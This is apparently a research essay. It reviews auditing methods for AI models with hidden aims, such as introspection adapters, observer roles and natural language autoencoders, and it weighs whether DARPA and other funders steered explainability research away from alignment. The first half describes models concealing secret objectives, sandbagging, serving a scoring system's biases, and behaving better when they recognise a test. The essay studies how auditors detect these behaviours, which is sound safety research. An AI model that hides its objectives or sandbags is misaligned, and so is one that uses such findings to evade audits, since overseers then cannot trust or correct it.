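If a model answered honestly, the easiest way to learn its aim would be to ask it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which a model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was right. They then gave the original and retrained models long tasks with a second objective to keep secret. The original model never admitted to the objective, while the retrained one almost always did and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. The retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

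This is a striking result for so little training, but the objective was written in the model's prompt, so the model only had to report that text. A performer's aim would come from training and might not be stated anywhere.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that come from training. They made hundreds of copies of a model, gave each a known behaviour, and trained one small add-on that makes any copy describe its own behaviour. On the 56 audit models, an agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. They reported 53% for the best prompting tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58%, so the add-on's lead over prompting may be only one percentage point.

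They also applied the add-on to a replica of the model from the 2025 audit game. With the add-on, the replica reported 16 of its 52 biases, up from two. It never mentioned the objective that all the biases served, which was to please the scoring system. An auditor would have had to infer that objective from the reported biases.

The add-on produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from the UK contest's sandbaggers and 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't sandbag. An auditor could use that difference only by asking many times and knowing the rate for models that don't sandbag. The add-on was weaker still on behaviours the model already had before the researchers made the copies, which is the case a company auditing its own model would mostly face. It reported two of these behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same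 behaviours later.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate observer role to the model and trains it to answer questions about what the assistant did or would do, instead of asking the assistant itself. The training rewards accurate answers rather than ones that please users. The tests covered behaviours that the researchers hadn't planted, such as changing an answer to suit the user or claiming to have run code. Each score below is the probability of ranking a bad case above a good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

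| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Ordinary assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |

Every method in this comparison had to answer without reasoning first. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer scored only 0.823, about the same as another model reading the transcript.

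The observer may do well because it shares the assistant's weights and can use the computation behind the answer. Two outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model with no such training scored higher, so those two may have been poor at the task. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage when they trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even a real advantage wouldn't amount to introspection, because a model can read its own activity without translating it first. This distinction needn't matter to an auditor if the reports are accurate.

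Accuracy is harder to check for natural language autoencoders, which put a model's activity into words. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that rebuilding the activity accurately from those words doesn't guarantee that they are true. If the part that writes the descriptions always swapped "cat" and "dog", and the part that reads them had learned the same swap, the rebuilding would be perfect but the descriptions would be wrong. In his experiment, a linear probe, the same simple method that beat SAEs at Google DeepMind, could detect from the activity whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Monitors who read the descriptions could recover little of this information.

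*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports more hopeful results. Letting the tool read more of the model's activity at once improved audit results and reduced false claims. The paper also reports that long training can make the tool worse at some audit tasks, even though every score improves early on.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

An auditor may find a planted flaw because planting it left traces. Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in their own work. In an early version, they trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to a planted secret. This left traces of the secret throughout the models' activity, which made the tools that examine the models' internals look unrealistically good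 on one kind. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

The way researchers plant a flaw can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models with a hidden decision rule and found that the original training had damaged the models' ability to converse and reason. When they retrained the models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most at finding the rule in models whose general abilities had recovered most. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that success depends heavily on how researchers train a behaviour in, even when the models are matched for how often they show it.

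Karvonen and colleagues looked for natural flaws instead. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 attempts, for instance, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short function that produces random numbers. The agent traced the mistake to the names of the function's inputs. When it changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

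They then gave another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs, but none of these made its predictions better than reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and with predictors from three companies.

They suggest a convincing reason. A secret planted in a model often shows up as a concept that nothing in the prompt mentions, but the cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt. An auditor can already see the names there, so a tool that reports "minimum and maximum" doesn't help her. She needs to know how those names are linked to the error. The natural language autoencoder stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Heat maps of X-rays have the same weakness, since they can mark the tag whether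 or not the network relies on it.

Karvonen's group, which includes three developers of natural language autoencoders, also re-examined four published successes of that tool. One was the discovery that faulty training data had made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved the researchers time, but they might have got the same idea by asking a chatbot.

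The study didn't let the tools change anything inside the model. An auditor who could do that would be running the experiment rather than predicting its result. But this is an important limit, because it rules out steering, the method that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests, a behaviour nobody had planted.

A performer would fall between the planted and the natural cases. Its aim would come from training and wouldn't appear in the prompt, so an auditor might spot it as an out-of-place concept. But the aim wouldn't have been planted in one short round of training. Cywiński and colleagues think that secrets which develop over long, complex training may be spread more widely through a network, and so be harder for their tools to find.

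## Did funders steer the field away from what alignment needs?

Few existing methods can expose a model that hides its aims, and most of the people who paid for explanations in the 2010s wanted them for other reasons. It is tempting to conclude that the funders are to blame. That charge depends on four premises:

1. Funders set the goals of explainability research.
2. Researchers followed the money.
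3. The resulting methods don't meet alignment's needs.
4. Without those funders, researchers would have done more work that does.

Funders steered the field away from what alignment needs only if all four conditions are true. For example, if a researcher who improved heat maps for DARPA in 2018 would otherwise have worked on making image classifiers more accurate, alignment lost nothing, whatever DARPA asked for.

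### Where DARPA's goals came from

DARPA's 2016 call is the best evidence that funders set the goals, because DARPA chose the user, the test problems and the measures of success. It had wanted something similar since at least 2010, before the deep learning boom, when it invited proposals for a smart camera that could watch an area, report suspicious activity and "explain its reasoning" by showing the relevant video. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes the 2010 call in a study of how the US Department of Defense asks for AI research.

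The methods, however, came mostly from researchers. The managers of the XAI programme later recalled that DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and working out its goals before it published the 2016 call. By 2015 researchers were already visualising the layers of neural networks, learning readable lists of rules and developing LIME. DARPA's three technical strategies closely match these lines of research. According to Jacovi's *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), computer scientists writing about explainable AI still cite the LIME paper more than any other computer science paper. DARPA's own contribution was to make an analyst or operator the user and to insist on tests with people.

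Widder and colleagues found a similar two-way influence in other military calls. They used software to search and group 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023, and read a selection closely. They argue that the calls steer researchers towards military problems, but that officials also fill the calls with techniques academics are excited about. In successive versions of a 2013 call for social scientists, for example, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm that was popular at the time.

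They also describe a recurring argument in funding calls, which they call "one small problem". The funder praises a technique, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix that. They don't discuss the XAI programme, but DARPA justified it in much the same way, arguing that machine learning was a dramatic success except that it couldn't explain itself to its users.

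The study has limits as evidence. Widder and colleagues are open critics of military funding, they chose which documents to read closely, and they studied what the department asked for, not what grant holders did. Some of their generalisations also don't fit DARPA's programme. They report that the department considered deep learning wholly unsuitable for military problems until about 2020 and that several calls excluded it, but DARPA's 2016 XAI call put deep learning at the centre.

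The early history of AI shows that a funder can pay for most of a field without setting its goals. In the 1960s ARPA, as DARPA was then called, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. But in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh calls AI's founders "brilliant boondogglers" who spent a little of the military's Cold War money on their own obsessions. According to the National Research Council, leading researchers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years of this funding. Then, in 1973, Congress barred the agency from funding research that wasn't directly related to military needs, and its grants came with more conditions. A funder's control therefore seems to depend more on how much it specifies than on how much it pays, and DARPA specified a lot in 2016.

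The premise is weaker for other funders. None of MYCIN's backers seems to have asked for explanations. Regulators did create demand for explanations, but the policies that Nannini and colleagues reviewed were often too vague to give researchers a precise goal.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Even a funder with precise goals has to persuade researchers to adopt them. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much this costs. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications on a particular topic. Myers compared the topics of these invitations with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied.

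He found that even a small change of subject takes a lot of money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the figures from an earlier draft. To move a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", the agency would have to quadruple the funds on offer, adding $1 million a year.

Scientists mostly applied for funding when the topic was already close to their own work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that scientists were more likely to apply when more money was available, but that similarity to their past work mattered far more. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

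At Myers's price, the $800,000 to $2 million a year that DARPA offered each XAI team would get one or two scientists to change topic slightly. The comparison is rough, because switching is probably cheaper for AI researchers, who can often use the same computers, than for biologists, who may need a different laboratory. Still, DARPA probably attracted mostly people already working on something close to its topic.

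This applies less to researchers early in their careers. A doctoral student has little earlier work to abandon, so a funder may change a field mainly through the students its grant holders recruit. That influence would take years to appear and could outlast the grants.

### What the counts of papers show

The number of papers on explanation rose after DARPA's teams started work in May 2017, as it should have if DARPA's money moved the whole field. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) includes five papers from 2014, three from 2015, and steadily more from 2016 onwards. *Explainable artificial intelligence for omics data*, a review of studies that apply explanation methods to large datasets on genes, proteins and other molecules, counts fewer than ten studies a year before 2017 and 92 in 2022. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence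 (XAI)*, Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) found very few papers before 2018, a steep rise after 2020, and a peak in 2023 and 2024.

But the timing fits DARPA's influence only loosely. The increase began before its teams could have published anything, and the steepest part came as the programme was ending or after it ended. Some of the growth may also reflect a change in terminology. Jacovi, who collected 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022, notes that the field is much older than its terminology. A search for "explainable AI" will miss older papers that studied the same subject under another name.

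In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by their citation links and found two clusters on interpretability, with about 5,000 papers between them, which grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. Research on robustness, which concerns AI systems that usually work but fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, took off at about the same time, from almost nothing before 2014. A programme on explanation can't account for the growth in robustness research. The success of deep learning probably can, because it made both problems more urgent.

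The United States led research in both interpretability and robustness. In interpretability, the EU was a close second and China was well behind, whereas in robustness, Chinese research grew rapidly and the EU didn't stand out. Toner and Acharya suggest that the GDPR, which the EU enacted in 2016, may have accelerated European research on explanations. Their only evidence is a coincidence of time and place, but it is better evidence that outside demand affected researchers' choice of subject than the overall rise in papers is.

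DARPA's influence can also be judged by whether researchers adopted its most distinctive demand, testing explanations on people. DARPA's own teams did so, but the practice spread slowly. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies of heat maps in 52 publications from 2016 to 2024, and in about half of those publications the user study was an add-on to a technical innovation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) started with 517 articles that looked relevant and kept only 58 after removing those that were off topic or had no empirical study. Most of the publications on heat maps appeared after 2020, so DARPA may have set an example that others were slow to follow. But user studies would be much more common if researchers had been following DARPA closely.

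The most direct test would be to count the funders acknowledged in XAI papers, but nobody seems to have published such a count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, includes one for AI safety papers. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences from 2019 to 2026, and found 2,328 on AI safety. The largest subject among these was interpretability, with 657 papers. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, far more than any other philanthropy.

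In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the post tracks, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. So most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible support from the organisations that care most about the subject. Some of them may have been motivated by other money, such as government grants or the prospect of a job at an AI company.

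### Built for another purpose, or useless?

The third premise, that the resulting methods don't meet alignment's needs, combines two claims. It's mostly true that funders wanted the methods for something else, but it doesn't follow that the methods are no good for alignment. Some methods have been useful for purposes their funders never had in mind, and some methods built to understand or oversee models have disappointed the researchers who built them.

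| | Useful on a task that resembles alignment work | Little use |
|---|---|---|
| Built for other purposes | Changing an input to see whether the output changes, the idea behind counterfactual explanations, traced Gemma's coding mistake to two names. A tool from DARPA's programme helped people find backdoors in image classifiers. | Heat maps gave no clear warning that a network relied on hospital tags unless the X-ray contained one. |
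| Built to understand or oversee models | Steering revealed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. | Sparse autoencoders added little in audits of models with hidden behaviours. |

Sparse autoencoders are the strongest evidence against the claim that funders steered the field away from what alignment needs. AI companies developed them without having to satisfy loan applicants or drone operators. If methods designed for alignment struggle too, the older methods' original purpose can't be the whole reason they fall short, and a large part of the reason must be that alignment's needs are hard to meet.

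The claim that funders steered the field away from alignment is more convincing for explanations that were tested only on whether people found them clear or followed the system's advice. Researchers could have kept improving those explanations without becoming better able to detect a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. But DARPA also wanted users to be able to predict a system's behaviour, which is closer to what alignment needs.

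### What else kept researchers away from alignment

The fourth premise is about what researchers would have done otherwise, and at least four causes besides funding affected that.

Publication habits have also shaped what the field studies. A new method with an attractive picture is publishable, while a careful test of someone else's method is usually harder to publish. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* found only 49 papers in its set that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing a new one. Researchers rewarded for new methods will produce them whether the money comes from DARPA or from a charity worried about alignment, as the rush of papers on sparse autoencoders suggests.

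Image classifiers were also easy to study. Researchers had large collections of labelled pictures, and a reader can see at once whether a heat map outlines a bird. The field's focus on images and its interest in what happens inside neural networks both predate DARPA's programme. The most cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability clusters, with more than twice the citations of the next, is Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, from 2014, which studies image classifiers and is an early attempt to see inside a neural network.

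Before about 2020, alignment researchers also had few models in which they could have studied the problem. An image classifier can't flatter a user or lie about whether code it wrote works. Some researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers, but recent audits needed models that could conceal information while holding a conversation.

Finally, few people in the field were worried about alignment. By the LessWrong post's count, nine of the 2,701 papers accepted at the three conferences in 2019 were about AI safety, or 0.3%. In 2026, with one of the conferences yet to take place, it was 999 of 11,979, or 8.3%. These figures understate the early work, much of which appeared on forums, but DARPA's programme can't have displaced much alignment research when so little existed.

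The timing of the growth favours these explanations over the charge, though not decisively. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous. The 11 development teams in DARPA's programme could hardly account for a jump that large, even if the programme's end in 2021 freed them to work on alignment.

### Displacement or addition?

A funder can increase one kind of research by drawing people away from another kind that alignment needs, or by attracting people who would have done neither. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 60 work on explanations for users and 40 study the insides of neural networks. A funder then pays for more research on explanations for users.

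| | Other AI research | Explanations for users | Insides of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| After, if the money displaces research on internals | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| After, if the money attracts people from elsewhere | 870 | 90 | 40 |
| After, if it also makes research on internals more popular | 860 | 90 | 50 |

The number of people working on explanations for users rises from 60 to 90 in all three cases, so a chart of XAI papers would look the same in each, even though only the first case supports the charge that funders steered the field away from what alignment needs.

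Some evidence suggests that the work funders wanted added to research on model internals rather than displacing it. Jacovi found that a growing share of the papers came from researchers who traditionally publish in two or more different fields, and that the number of papers in medicine grew exponentially. A geneticist who uses SHAP to interpret her data would probably not have reverse engineered a language model otherwise. DARPA also paid for some research on internals, including some by Bau's group. The programme's managers believe that it stimulated research well beyond its own teams. They have an interest in thinking so, but if they are right, researchers on internals may have benefited too.

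The case for displacement is that the researchers closest to DARPA's topic in 2017 were probably also the most likely to study the insides of networks. Myers found that targeted calls draw people whose work is already close to the topic, and he found signs that targeted grants attract more productive scientists. Even a small programme could therefore have occupied some of the researchers alignment most needed. Few of them would probably have chosen alignment in 2017, when there were few colleagues, few suitable models and hardly any grants, but a handful of talented people can matter a lot in a small field.

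### Whether the labs steer more than DARPA did

If DARPA's influence deserves suspicion, so does that of AI companies. DARPA could pay researchers to work on one question, but anyone could still study an image classifier without its permission. An AI company can keep a model's design secret and decide who may look inside it, and its own releases and accidents can give its researchers many of the problems they study.

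The companies also influence research that other organisations lead. By the LessWrong post's count, OpenAI had staff on 74 of the safety papers, Anthropic on 51 and Google DeepMind on 107, though Google DeepMind led only 42. The post attributes the difference to lab researchers, who often co-author or mentor projects led elsewhere. Their help is valuable to a student, but it also gives a company's employee a say in what the student works on.

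The labs deserve credit for the most ambitious version of the project and for applying it to the largest models, though few others could have worked on those models, partly because the labs wouldn't give them access. But the labs weren't alone in paying for research on the insides of networks. Olah's research began years before Open Philanthropy made the first awards from its alignment call, but researchers in natural language processing and some of DARPA's teams were also studying the insides of networks in those years.

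In some ways the labs have repeated ARPA's history. Haigh quotes Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, as writing that if the field served the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". The labs similarly indulged Olah and his colleagues for years. By 2025 and 2026, interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were prioritizing work that would be useful soon more than they had before, as ARPA's grant holders had to after 1973. Congress forced the change at ARPA, while the labs' researchers mostly present theirs as their own decision.

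### How to test the weakest premise

The fourth premise is the weakest. Most researchers would probably have stayed away from alignment even if DARPA had never published its call.

DARPA may have the data for a better test, since it presumably kept its assessments of the proposals it received in 2016. An investigator with access to them could compare teams that narrowly won funding with teams that narrowly missed it, then classify what each group published over the next five years. If the losing teams did more research on the insides of networks than the winners, that would suggest the programme drew researchers away from such work. If the losing teams went back to improving classifiers instead, the charge would be wrong for this programme.

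DARPA chose only 11 development teams, so the investigator would need to include several other programmes for a reliable answer. Applicants to Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences would be good additions, because they would also show whether money meant for alignment produces new work or mostly goes to people who would have done it anyway.

The comparison would still miss students who chose a subject because a famous funder had made it look promising. Finding them would require checking, for thousands of papers, what the researchers had worked on before and which funders they acknowledged. Jacovi's public collection, which records each paper's authors and references, would be a good place to start. A language model could do much of the reading, as one did for the LessWrong count.
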